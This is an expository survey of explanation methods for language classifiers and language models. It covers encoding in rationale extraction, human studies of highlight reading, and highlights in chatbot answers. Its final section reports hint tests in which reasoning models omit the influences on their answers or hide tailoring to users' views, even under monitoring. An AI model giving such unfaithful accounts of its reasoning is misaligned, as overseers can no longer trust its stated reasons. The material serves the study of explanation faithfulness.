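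Their proposed repair adds a second selector as an attacker, which searches positive reviews for words that the predictor will label negative, and vice versa. The predictor is then trained to favor neither label when given the words the attacker finds. On reviews of beer's appearance, with about 10% of the words selected, this raised accuracy from 79.7% to 82.8% and raised the highlights' overlap with words that people had marked from 48.8 to 57.8 out of 100. But overlap with human choices measures plausibility, and a plausible highlight can still fail to show what determined the label.

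### The film about Iran

Jacovi and Goldberg invented a film review to show how:

"Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short."

Suppose 70% of training reviews containing "disappointed" are negative, since people also write "not disappointed", but 90% of those mentioning Iran are negative. (These percentages are invented too.) The developers have also trained the selector to imitate highlights made by people, who avoid giving "Iran" as a reason for disliking a film.

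The selector can satisfy both demands by using "Iran" to classify a review as negative and then passing "disappointed" to the predictor. If it highlights "disappointed" only in reviews that also mention Iran, that word will indicate a negative label about 90% of the time. "Disappointed" is then as informative as "Iran", although the predictor never receives "Iran". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the label to positive.

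This is the dominant selector, which decides from one part of the text and then passes the predictor a different part that will lead it to the same answer. A reader who sees "disappointed" will think the model misjudged a mildly critical remark. A developer might then add more reviews with "not disappointed" to the training data, but the model would still mark down films about Iran.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers both the hidden codes and the dominant selector. A highlight is "encoding" if, for some highlights that the selector actually produces,

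*P*(label | these words, and the selector chose them) ≠ *P*(label | these words)

If the two sides are equal, the selector's choice of these words gives no information about the label beyond what the words themselves give. For the film review, the chance of a negative label is 0.9 on the left side and 0.7 on the right. The gap is much larger for a single pixel of a digit.

Encoding can occur even when all the features involved are sensible ones to use. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan may be worth looking at, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be. The selector can read the troponin value and pass on only the relevant image. They proved that an optimal jointly trained model leaves out features that only determine which other features matter, so a doctor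 would see the scan but not the blood test that made it relevant.

Puli and colleagues reduce this situation to three fair coins, *a*, *b* and *c*. The label matches *a* 90% of the time if *c* is 1, and matches *b* 90% of the time if *c* is 0. The selector highlights *a* if *c* is 1 and *b* if *c* is 0. If *a* is 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.7, but if the selector also highlighted *a*, the probability is 0.9. The extra 0.2 comes from *c*, which the highlight never shows.

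Erasure doesn't reveal the omission. With *c* equal to 1, removing *a* leaves *b* and *c*, which carry no information about the label, so a test that checks whether the remaining input still predicts the label will give this highlight a perfect score. Jethani and colleagues proposed a test that trains a separate evaluator on random selections so that it can't learn the selector's code. But *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports that highlights built deliberately to encode a label could still pass it. Puli and colleagues offer a replacement that measures the gap between the two probabilities, and they used it to find encoding in explanations that a language model generated for film reviews.

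### What readers take a highlight to mean

The problem with the Iran highlight is hard to describe in the usual vocabulary, because the highlight is both faithful, in that the predictor saw only "disappointed", and plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers' notion of faithfulness was incomplete, and they borrow two terms from the study of how people explain behaviour.

Causal attribution describes the chain of events behind an action. In a select-then-predict model, that chain is the selector hiding some words and the predictor labeling the text from the rest. Social attribution adds an intention, as when we say that someone drank water because she was thirsty. People readily supply intentions. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, participants described animated shapes as if they had emotions and purposes. Someone who sees a highlight will likewise form an idea of what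 it was for.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe two natural ways to interpret a highlight. A reader may take it as a summary, made before the decision and without regard to it, that contains everything the decision was based on. Or they may take it as evidence, chosen after the decision to support it and sufficient to justify the same label. A select-then-predict model appears to summarise the text and then classify the summary. But if the selector has learned the task, it may predict the label first and then choose words to fit it, so that the real sequence is predict, select, predict. In that case the highlight isn't a summary, because it was chosen to fit a label. It isn't evidence for the real decision either, because that decision was made inside the selector and may have been based on other words.

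They therefore ask for aligned faithfulness, meaning that the explanation gives accurate causal information about the decision and the model behaves as people will assume from reading the explanation. The Iran highlight meets only the first condition.

Shanklin and colleagues make a similar point, that someone has to state what an explanation claims before anyone can check it, but here the claim comes from the reader. The definition is therefore hard to apply, because readers differ and, as Jacovi and Goldberg accept, expectations depend on the task and the use. Jacovi and Goldberg arrived at the two readings by argument, without surveying anyone.

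They firmly reject making highlights more plausible as a solution. People read an explanation to understand the decision, while a plausible explanation serves to persuade them, and the two aims conflict whenever the model is wrong. The film review supports their view, since training on human highlights caused the selector to hide "Iran".

Zheng and colleagues argue instead that readers can't understand a highlight without understanding how the selector chose it. They replaced single words in film reviews with close substitutes and looked only at cases where the model's label stayed the same. The highlight still changed in 33.5% of these cases for one model and 22.6% for another. In the first model, most of the changes affected words other than the one replaced. The researchers then showed ten examples to graduate students who knew machine learning and asked them to match highlights to the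 original and altered versions of other sentences. The students got 45 of 80 right, about as many as they would by guessing. The study is small, but the students were unusually well prepared for the task.

### Decide first, then highlight

Jacovi and Goldberg propose to make the order of events match the reading of a highlight as evidence. In their scheme, predict-select-verify, the predictor first labels the full text:

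*ŷ* = *m*ₚ(*x*)

The selector then chooses a highlight *h*, and a check confirms that the same predictor gives the same label to the highlighted words alone:

*m*ₚ(*h* ⊙ *x*) = *ŷ*

The selector can't hide an answer in the highlight because the answer already exists. The highlight also can't make the model less accurate, whereas select-then-predict models often do worse than classifiers that read the whole text. In Jacovi and Goldberg's comparison, three select-then-predict models made between 13% and 22% more errors on IMDb reviews.

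Many highlights will pass the check, but some of them will be useless. The word "nice" might be enough for a positive label in a long, mixed product review, but a buyer would learn very little from it. To choose better highlights, Jacovi and Goldberg use the observation that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" explains why he drank something, but not why he drank water rather than tea.

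A contrastive highlight explains why a model chose one label rather than another. The automatic version finds the longest highlight that would have produced the other label, then adds as few words as possible to bring back the model's actual label. In one example, the model filed a news story headlined "Siemens Says Cellphone Flaw May Hurt Users and Its Profit" under science and technology, although the correct topic was business. The model would have chosen business from the body of the story alone, but adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline was enough to switch it to technology. A developer can use this to see which words caused the error.

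The film about Iran is a harder test for the scheme. Suppose the predictor reads the whole review and labels it negative mainly because of "Iran". The selector proposes "disappointed", the predictor labels that word negative too, and the check succeeds, but "Iran" is still hidden. Jacovi and Goldberg promise only that the highlight supports the decision, not that it includes everything behind it. A reader who sees one word marked may not realize that the highlight can leave out other reasons.

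The contrastive version does better here. If the review would be positive without "Iran", the longest highlight with a positive label is probably everything except that word, and adding "Iran" restores the negative label. But the result depends on the starting point. In the manual version, the user picks the words that seem to favour the other label. A user who starts from "Interesting movie" could be shown either "Iran" or "disappointed" as the word that makes the label negative, because either might be enough.

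Predict-select-verify therefore works well for a developer looking for errors but poorly for the rejected loan applicant, who needs to know the real basis of the decision. The highlighted reason may have been enough to produce the decision by itself without being the reason the model used.

The check also shares the erasure tests' problem with fragments. Zheng and colleagues raise this objection, and they prefer highlights that exist before the prediction and cause it. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) connects the objection to social attribution, because people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data. If the model was never trained on masked texts, its output on them partly reflects the random numbers it started from, which no reader would guess. The paper's remedy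 is to include heavily masked texts in training, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets. Jacovi and Goldberg had already trained their predictor on randomly highlighted texts, a similar precaution, so the objection weakens their scheme less than it would a check on an ordinary classifier.

Specialists may reject the highlights even when the model decides first. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) examines classifiers that predict whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. One of its two methods searches for a short passage that supports the label the model has already predicted and could replace the full text. According to the title, legal experts disagreed with the results, but a passage that looks wrong to a lawyer may, like Don's full stop, accurately show what the classifier used.

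### Limiting what the selector can do

Researchers still build select-then-predict models using the original design. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) also multiplies the text by a mask, and it penalizes highlights more the further their length is from a target. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions* repeats the earlier claim that restricting the classifier to the selected words ensures that those words were responsible for the classification. The example of the one-pixel digits shows that this claim is too strong.

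Restricting the selector is a more promising approach. Jacovi and Goldberg wrote that a highlight could work as a true summary if the selector had no access to the task, and that no model at the time met this condition. *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026) moves in that direction. Its selector learns to find sentences that support any of a fixed list of variables, and a separate classifier then predicts the outcome from those sentences. Because the selector is trained on the variables, it is less likely to encode the outcome in its choice of sentences. The researchers also try a classifier that receives the whole report along with the selected sentences, but that version no longer guarantees that unselected text played no part in the prediction.

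*MIL-BERT* (Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh, 2026) removes most of the separation between selector and predictor. The model cuts a long document into overlapping passages, usually of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and scores every passage for every class. In the main version, the highest passage score for a class becomes the document's score for that class. The same score selects the passage and determines the label, so the selector can't make a separate decision. And since the model encodes each passage separately, a mention of Iran on page one can't cause it to select "disappointed" on page nine.

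If both words are in the same passage, the reader sees the passage but doesn't learn which word mattered. To find out, Cadigan and colleagues colour the words with integrated gradients, which gives an ordinary heat map whose faithfulness isn't guaranteed by construction. In a passage the model had scored as politically left-leaning, the heat map highlighted "fossil fuel industry".

The design also suits only some tasks. A single passage can reveal a celebrity's gender or occupation, and the design beat the previous best system at identifying these from tweets. It did worse on age and fame, presumably because the evidence for those is spread over many tweets.

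## How people read highlighted words

Jacovi and Goldberg worked out how readers interpret highlighted words without testing their account on readers. A year later, they and Schuff, with other colleagues, ran three experiments with readers. Readers mostly concluded that the model relied more on words with a darker colour, as researchers usually assume they will. But their conclusions also depended on factors unrelated to the score that the colour represents, such as the number of letters in the word.

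### One word at a time

In the first experiment, 50 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, looked at 150 short sentences from customer reviews. Every word had a red background whose strength supposedly showed how much the word mattered to an AI system judging whether the review was positive. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought one randomly chosen word in each sentence had been to the model, giving 7,500 ratings in total.

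Schuff and colleagues drew each word's colour strength at random, separately for each participant, instead of taking it from a model. A sentiment classifier would tend to colour "terrible" dark and "the" pale. If people then rated "terrible" highly, nobody could tell whether they were responding to the word's colour, length or meaning. With random colours, "terrible" is pale as often as it is dark. Random maps look senseless, but the faithful map of Don's review did too.

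The experiment tests whether people give the same rating to words of the same colour. Nobody can say which number from 1 to 7 is correct for a medium red, so the test doesn't rely on a correct rating. If long words get higher ratings than equally red short ones, something other than the colour is influencing the reader.

To separate the influences, the researchers fitted a generalized additive mixed model (GAMM), which treats a person's impression of a word as a sum:

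impression = *f*₁(colour) + *f*₂(word length) + *f*₃(sentence length) + … + person + sentence

Each *f* is a curve estimated from the data, so an effect can rise and then fall. The "person" term accounts for some people giving high ratings to everything, and another term accounts for some people responding to colour more strongly than others. Cut-off points then turn the impression into a rating. In the first experiment, an impression between 3.29 and 5.15 counts as a 4. The curve for word length shows how the impression changes with length when colour and all other factors stay the same.

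### What changed the ratings besides colour

The second experiment also used random colours, but with 25 German speakers, longer German sentences and an imaginary fact-checking system. The third used English reviews again, but with real scores, which the researchers calculated by applying integrated gradients to a working sentiment classifier. Its 60 participants also saw two alternative displays, so only a third of their 9,000 ratings are of ordinary heat maps.

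| Factor | English, random colours | German, random colours | English, real scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | yes | yes | yes |
| Word length | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no |
| Time in the experiment | yes | yes | no |
| Rank of the colour within the sentence | yes | no | yes |
| Positive or negative meaning | yes | not tested | no |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no |
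| Capital letters | no | yes | no |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no |

*Factors with a statistically significant effect on ratings of ordinary heat maps, from Schuff and colleagues.*

Colour had by far the largest effect on people's ratings. The usual test statistic for such models, *F*, was about 729 for colour in the first experiment, against 4.4 for the colour's rank, 4.2 for word length and about 2 or less for everything else. *F* measures how clearly a factor shows up in the data, not how many points it adds to a rating, but colour was just as far ahead in the fitted curves. So people did understand the map's main message. The distortions matter most when two words have similar colours, because a longer word can then seem more important than a slightly redder short one.

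Word length is the best-established distortion. A longer word has a larger coloured box behind it, and the researchers think people respond to the amount of red as well as its strength. In English, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell, and the size of the box can't explain the fall. In German, they rose until about fifteen letters and levelled off.

The box is an example of what Schuff and colleagues call a visual perception bias. Another is that people judged colours against each other instead of against a fixed scale. One participant gave "Best" a 2 because other words in the sentence were a deeper red. A word could therefore seem less important when the words around it got darker, even if its own score stayed the same. People also gave lower ratings overall in long sentences, perhaps because seeing so many shades made them reluctant to use the top of the scale.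 A manager who compares the maps of a short review and a long one could easily read the same shade differently in each.

A second group of distortions comes from readers' existing beliefs. In the first experiment, words with a strongly positive or negative meaning got higher ratings than neutral words of the same colour. The researchers suspect that people rated how much a word would matter to them, which is easier to judge than how much it mattered to the model. Participants' comments support this. One participant, asked to rate a red full stop like the one in Don's review, couldn't see why it would matter and chose a 3, "even though the AI coded it as red color".

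That participant saw the colour but decided not to believe it. A rating doesn't show whether someone misread the map or read it correctly and doubted it, and in this experiment the doubters were right, because the colours weren't based on any model. With real scores, the effect of a word's meaning narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). The ratings are therefore much better evidence for the influence of word length than of belief.

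The third bias is a learning effect. Ratings rose gradually over the 150 English sentences and over roughly the first half of the German ones. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people rate cautiously at first, to leave room for more extreme examples, and adjust once they have seen the whole range. "Now I understand the range of red colors better", one participant wrote. The researchers left out a practice round so that they could observe such effects. People may therefore read the same shade as less important in their first heat map than in their hundredth.

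The factors that appeared in only one experiment deserve less confidence, though some have plausible explanations. German capitalises all nouns, which may be why capital letters affected ratings in the German experiment. In the model, a word with an initial capital gained about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale. A word entirely in capitals gained about one point, but that estimate is very uncertain. Numbers and expressions of time such as "today" also got high ratings in the German experiment, perhaps because people would check those first in a factual claim. However, some effects may be missing from the third experiment only because it had 3,000 ratings of ordinary maps, compared with 7,500 in the first.

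These people were all members of the public, and they reported an impression but didn't have to act on it. Don's manager might change her software because of a map, so she could study it more carefully than they did, or less carefully because she has four hundred reviews to get through. The question also didn't define "important", although a deletion score and a gradient score measure different things. Someone who knows which score the colour represents might read it differently.

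### Bars and corrected colours

Schuff and colleagues tested two fixes in the third experiment. The simpler one replaces the coloured background with a bar for each word. All bars have the same width, so a word's length no longer affects the size of its highlight, and each bar has a frame that shows where 0 and 1 are.

The other repair keeps the heat map but changes its colours to cancel the reader's expected errors. The fitted model from the first experiment can predict the impression that any word will make in any colour. The researchers chose an imaginary reference word and defined the bias of a real word as

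bias = impression(this word, corrected colour) − impression(reference word, original colour)

If the bias is positive, people are likely to overrate the word, so the program makes the word slightly paler. If the bias is negative, the program makes the word redder. Each change also alters how the other words rank, so the program goes through the sentence repeatedly, making smaller changes each time. In a sentence that began "many thanks", the program made "thanks" paler and the other words redder.

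This removed between 76% and 100% of the bias in the published examples, according to the model's predictions, but people's actual ratings were less encouraging.

| Factor | Ordinary colours | Bars | Corrected colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | no | yes |
| Time in the experiment | no | yes | no |
| Rank within the sentence | yes | yes | yes |
| Word frequency | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | no | no | yes |
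| Positive or negative meaning | no | no | yes |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no |
| Capital letters | no | no | yes |

*Factors with a statistically significant effect in the third experiment of Schuff and colleagues.*

The bars removed the effect of word length, as intended. The researchers had also expected the frame to stop people from comparing words with each other, but the effect of rank was as clear as before. With corrected colours, the ratings no longer drifted over time. The researchers count this as a success, but it is a modest one because the drift with ordinary colours was not statistically significant in this experiment either. The correction also changed the effect of word length and introduced a strong effect of sentence length. Neither the bars nor the colour correction reduced the number of factors that distorted the ratings.

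One reason may be that the correction relied on ratings from 50 other people who had seen random colours. A more basic drawback is that the corrected colours are deliberately inaccurate, chosen so that an average reader gets the right impression of the scores. A reader who isn't average, or who has learned to allow for long words, will get a false impression.

Readers may also dislike bars. Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, asked five medical experts to sort 1,000 research abstracts by type of study, with attention weights shown as a coloured background, as darker or lighter text, or as a bar under each word. The experts found the bars the most frustrating display and the least helpful for every type of article, even though specialists in data visualization recommend length because people judge it more accurately than colour. Bars averaged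 between 1.6 and 1.8 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 2.1 to 2.6 for coloured backgrounds. The experts rated none of the displays highly, but gave more than 4 out of 5 to a plain statement of the model's predicted probability.

This is compatible with the results on word length, because Carvallo and colleagues measured how helpful people found a display, and an accurate display can still be irritating. Five people is also a very small sample. But if a hospital switched to bars for accuracy, its doctors might stop looking at them.

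The choice of display can push readers' judgments in opposite directions. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), people rated how biased a set of statements was. Compared with a control group that saw no indicator, those who saw the biased wording highlighted perceived more bias, and those who saw a bar perceived less.

Some readers want a written explanation rather than better highlighting. In the fake-review study in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, the great majority of participants judged word highlighting negatively, though a few liked it for a quick look. One participant asked for a short note beside the highlights explaining why they were relevant. Someone would then have to check whether that note was faithful to the model.

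### The "York" in "New York"

A heat map gives "New" and "York" separate colours, but people read them as one name. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested whether the colour of one word changes how important the next word seems. They used the same rating task with 150 sentences from Wikipedia. A sentence might describe a company "headquartered in New York since its IPO", and the imaginary system was deciding whether it was a fact. Of the 100 people in the analysis, 64 saw random colours and 36 saw scores from SHAP, a widely used Shapley method, applied to a real language model.

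The researchers treated two neighbouring words as a unit if they formed a grammatical phrase and occurred together unusually often in Wikipedia. "New York" passes both tests, while "York since" does not. They then added the colour difference between a word and each of its neighbours to the statistical model.

With random colours, the researchers found two opposite effects. If "York" is medium red and "New" is darker, people rate "York" as more important than its own colour warrants, an effect psychologists call assimilation. If "since" is darker instead, people rate "York" as less important because it looks pale by comparison, an effect called contrast. They draw their explanation from earlier psychological work, which found that people who attend to a whole tend to assimilate its parts, while people who attend to details tend to contrast them.

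When the colours showed SHAP scores instead of being random, only the word on the right clearly affected how important a word seemed, and only within a phrase. A pale "New" seemed more important next to a dark "York", but a medium-red "New" seemed less important. Jacovi and colleagues suspect that the pattern differed because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on each other, whereas random colours don't. Both experiments showed that neighbours can matter, but they differed on which ones, so nobody could yet build a reliable correction from the results. The researchers describe the study as proof that such effects exist.

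The neighbour effects are also tiny. With random colours, *F* was between 0.5 and 1.5 for the significant neighbour effects and 581 for the word's own colour. But random colours cover the whole range evenly, so they may make colour look more dominant than it is in practice. With colours based on SHAP scores, *F* was about 19 for colour and 4.4 for word length. Part of the drop for colour may come from the smaller number of participants. Even so, distortion may affect readers of real heat maps more than the experiment with random colours suggests.

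The study is perhaps more valuable as a check on the earlier results. Word length affected ratings in both of its experiments, as it had in the three earlier ones. Ratings drifted over time in four of the five experiments. Sentence length made no difference in either new experiment, so its effect looks less certain.

A better colour scheme would solve only part of the problem with highlighting "New York". Single-word scores rely on the linearity assumption, which fails for a name as it does for "not bad". Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should report importance word by word at all. A single score for "New York" would match how people read it, but it would be faithful only if the model also treats the name as a unit.

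### Guessing what a model will answer

Ratings show what people say about a map. Tests of simulatability study understanding in another way, by asking people to predict the model's output. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, point out that if a model is usually right, a person can predict its output by answering the question correctly and ignoring the explanation.

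Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its content is believable instead of by its logic. For example, the argument "all cats are animals, and no animals can fly, so no cats can fly" is logically valid. Replacing "cats" with "birds" keeps it valid, but people reject that version more often. Similarly, someone predicting a model's answer may rely on what they believe to be true instead of what the highlights show.

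González and colleagues trained a model to be wrong in a predictable way. It finds the last word of the question in a passage and gives that word as its answer. Asked when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded, it answers "recorded". They compared it with a model trained to answer correctly. The 123 participants selected the words they expected the model to give, and saw its real answer after each attempt. Some saw no highlights, while others saw highlights on the ten words scored highest by plain gradients or by integrated gradients.

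| Model | Highlights | Matched the model's answer | Matched the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 45% | 46% |
| Ordinary | integrated gradients | 84% | 88% |
| Ordinary | plain gradients | 79% | 81% |
| Last-word rule | none | 16% | 48% |
| Last-word rule | integrated gradients | 58% | 22% |
| Last-word rule | plain gradients | 69% | 6% |

*Participants' predictions after the first 15 questions, from González and colleagues.*

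When people had to predict the answers of a model that was almost always wrong, they kept giving the correct answer if they saw no highlights. They didn't work out the model's simple rule, even though they had already seen its real answer at least 15 times. Highlights helped a great deal. After seeing highlights based on plain gradients for a while, people nearly stopped giving the correct answer and mostly predicted the model's wrong one. An explanation can therefore overcome belief bias. But the test doesn't prove that people understood the rule, because the highlighted words may have included the model's answer and narrowed the choice.

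The ranking of the two methods also changed, with integrated gradients scoring higher than plain gradients on the ordinary model but 11 points lower on the last-word model. When the model is good, this kind of test partly measures how well the highlights help people find the correct answer.

The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which 48 people compared the highlights from two models side by side and chose the better model. When the alternative was the last-word model, they chose correctly 89% of the time with plain gradients and 95% with integrated gradients. The researchers then replaced the last-word model with a smaller model that was clearly worse than the ordinary one but made sensible attempts. People still chose correctly 85% of the time with plain gradients, but only 52% of the time with integrated gradients, which is about chance. In half of their comments, they said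 the highlighted words were irrelevant.

González and colleagues do not conclude that integrated gradients are the worse explanation, because the highlighted words that seemed irrelevant may have been the ones the model used. If so, an engineer could learn more from them than a layperson could. Tests with human readers can therefore favour a less faithful method when the words it highlights seem more relevant.

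Crowdworkers may be especially prone to this bias. Psychologists have found that people rely more on their beliefs under time pressure, and people who earn a fixed sum per task have a reason to hurry. The same concern applies to the rating experiments. But many people who use AI systems at work are also in a hurry, so they may be prone to the bias too.

### Highlights in chatbot answers

Language models can now put highlights in their own answers. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) instructed models to repeat the user's question with its key facts marked, then write out their reasoning and mark each place where they used one of those facts. The reader sees the marks as coloured highlights and can trace a number in the answer back to the question. The model chooses these marks as it writes, so they are closer to a self-explanation than to a heat map, whose colours come from measuring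 what affected the output.

Marking the facts made the models slightly more accurate on most tasks. To test how the highlights affected readers, the researchers asked 63 students to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw the text with highlights and the other saw it without them. Each student judged ten answers, with at most two minutes for each and no scratch paper.

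| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers judged correctly | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 55% | 72% |

*From Nguyen and colleagues.*

With highlights, students were faster and accepted more of the right answers, but they also accepted 45% of the wrong ones, compared with 28% without highlights. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Without highlights, they were 51 percentage points more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, but with highlights the difference was only 39 points.

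Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights still help overall, because models are usually right. They weight readers' accuracy on right and wrong answers by how often the model is correct. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. Based on the students' results, readers with highlights would accept about 760 of the right answers and 45 of the wrong ones. Readers without highlights would accept about 709 and 28. Highlights would therefore lead readers to accept 51 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones, a net gain if both count equally. Often they don't, because rejecting a right answer may take only a few minutes of checking, while accepting a wrong dose or a wrong sum in a contract may do far more harm.

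Based on the students' figures, the gain in overall accuracy also disappears unless the model is right more than about 75% of the time. The researchers estimate that highlights lower overall accuracy on a set of spatial puzzles, where their models mostly fell below that level.

The scoring probably exaggerates the difference. If a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded that the student had judged the answer "incorrect". Students without highlights were slower, so they presumably ran out of time more often. This would have raised their score on wrong answers, where they got credit for catching the error, and lowered it on right answers. Both gaps may therefore be smaller than they look. The results also varied widely between students.

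The examples that fooled people suggest that accurate highlights can make a wrong answer look right. In one passage about a football match, a kicker scored three field goals in the last quarter, from 46, 19 and 37 yards. The model highlighted only the first two and answered "two". Readers who checked the highlighted facts found that they matched the passage, and accepted the answer. In another example, the model highlighted all the right numbers but left out a subtraction. The highlights correctly showed where the numbers came from, but not whether the calculation was complete.

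Other ways of presenting reasoning have made errors easier to find. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), a study with 125 participants, people detected 73.5% of errors in ordinary reasoning text. They detected between 80.6% and 85.6% with three interactive versions, and did best with the one that showed the reasoning as a graph. These displays may help because they take readers through the steps, which makes a missing step easier to notice. Highlighting only a few facts gives readers a reason to skip the rest of the text.

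Highlights can also mark the passages a reader should doubt. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating a model's uncertainty about each part of its answer, warns that readers may assume the unmarked parts have been verified when they haven't. The danger is greatest when a model repeats the same false statement every time, because methods that look for inconsistency won't mark it. The paper argues this without testing it, but the students who overlooked the third field goal made a similar mistake.

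*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which highlighting doubtful passages reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. The paper's own interviews with eight chatbot users suggest that even a plain label can be hard to interpret. When an answer came with a confidence percentage, some took it as the chance that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was accurate, and others as the share that came from the cited source. Several people switched between these interpretations during a single interview. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked its answer, so there was no need to verify it.

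## Language models that explain their own answers

A self-explanation is easier to read than a heat map because it needs no key. But a reader can understand every word without knowing whether the stated reason affected the answer, as with the generated sentence about praise in Don's review.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of one model's explanation for its choice. A prompt gave the language model Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and asked for a short story about two of them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 attempts, and its reasoning text gave the show's popularity as the reason. The show was also first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 attempts. The show is popular, but the explanation left out the main cause of the choice, which was the show's position on the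 list.

Omissions like this are unsurprising given how models learn to explain. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* that language models learn to imitate how people explain human decisions. Developers also train models to be coherent and helpful, and Herrewijnen and colleagues add that models tend to agree with their users. As a result, the reasons models give usually sound right.

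Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that self-explanations are faithful, partly because a model writes the explanation by the same process as the answer, without any information about how that process went. The claim that it has no such information is too strong, because a Transformer writing an explanation can still use the numbers it calculated when it processed the question. But its ordinary training does little to reward reporting those numbers accurately. Asking for an explanation may also change the answer being explained.

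Reasoning text has an advantage over an explanation written after the answer, because it comes first and can affect the answer. But other things can also affect the answer, and the text may not mention them.

### Planting a hint

Researchers most often test self-explanations by adding something that could change a model's answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. For example, they ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D". If the model switches to D, the hint is probably the cause, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

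*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this design to a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, who put cues into prompts, such as an expert's suggested answer or a pattern in the positions of the right answers. These shifted the models' answers, but the explanations didn't mention the cues.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested six kinds of hint on "reasoning models", which developers train to write long reasoning texts before they answer. According to Young's account of their paper, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had influenced its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The reasoning texts that left out the hint tended to be longer, so readers can't assume that a long text mentions everything that influenced the answer.

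DeepSeek-R1 did better on another test. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that it described the hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training. Reasoning models therefore seem better at describing what influenced their answers, but the same model scored 39% on one test and 59% on the other.

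Young then tried the six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. When a hint influenced their answers, the models mentioned it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. This rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. The models mentioned hints that appealed to consistency least often, at 35.5% overall, followed by hints that gave the user's opinion, at 53.9%.

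These percentages also depend on the method used to classify mentions. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 influenced answers, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that gave the user's opinion, some of the methods agreed hardly more than they would have by chance. A difference of five or ten points between two studies may therefore be due more to the scoring than to the models.

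Users who see only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint. A keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer, but the gap may also arise because final answers are usually much shorter.

Real hints are often less obvious than a professor's opinion. An AI agent that searches its user's email may learn the user's politics and adjust its advice to match. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models ...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 15 open-weight models. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model receives a clue to the user's political views. The clue is either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it comes either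 in the user's message or through a software tool.

Gema and colleagues required the reasoning text to state a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference, which is stricter than requiring only a mention. All 15 models did this less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. They also did it less often when the clue came through a tool instead of the user's message, with a drop of 8 to 77 percentage points depending on the model. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close this gap. Hint tests that put everything in the user's message may therefore make agents look more open than they are.

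### Blaming the hint every time

A model that attributed every answer to the hint would get a perfect score on a test that included only answers the hint had influenced. Karvonen and colleagues therefore included answers that the hint had hardly affected. They used online posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly in a dispute, and added the user's own verdict as the hint. The model's verdict matched the user's in every case they kept, but in half of them it would usually have been the same without the hint. They then asked the model why it had given that verdict.

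| Who explained the answer | Opinion had changed the answer | Opinion had made little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 61% | 31% |
| Claude Opus, reading the Qwen models' answers | 100% | 100% |

*Share of explanations that named the user's opinion as a cause, from Karvonen and colleagues.*

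The training used thousands of explanations from another AI system, which had edited prompts and measured how the answers changed. The smaller model learned to name the user's opinion but not to tell when the opinion mattered, so its rise from 1% to 84% would wrongly look like a great success in an ordinary hint test. The larger model partly learned when the opinion mattered, but it still named the opinion in almost a third of the cases where it had made little difference.

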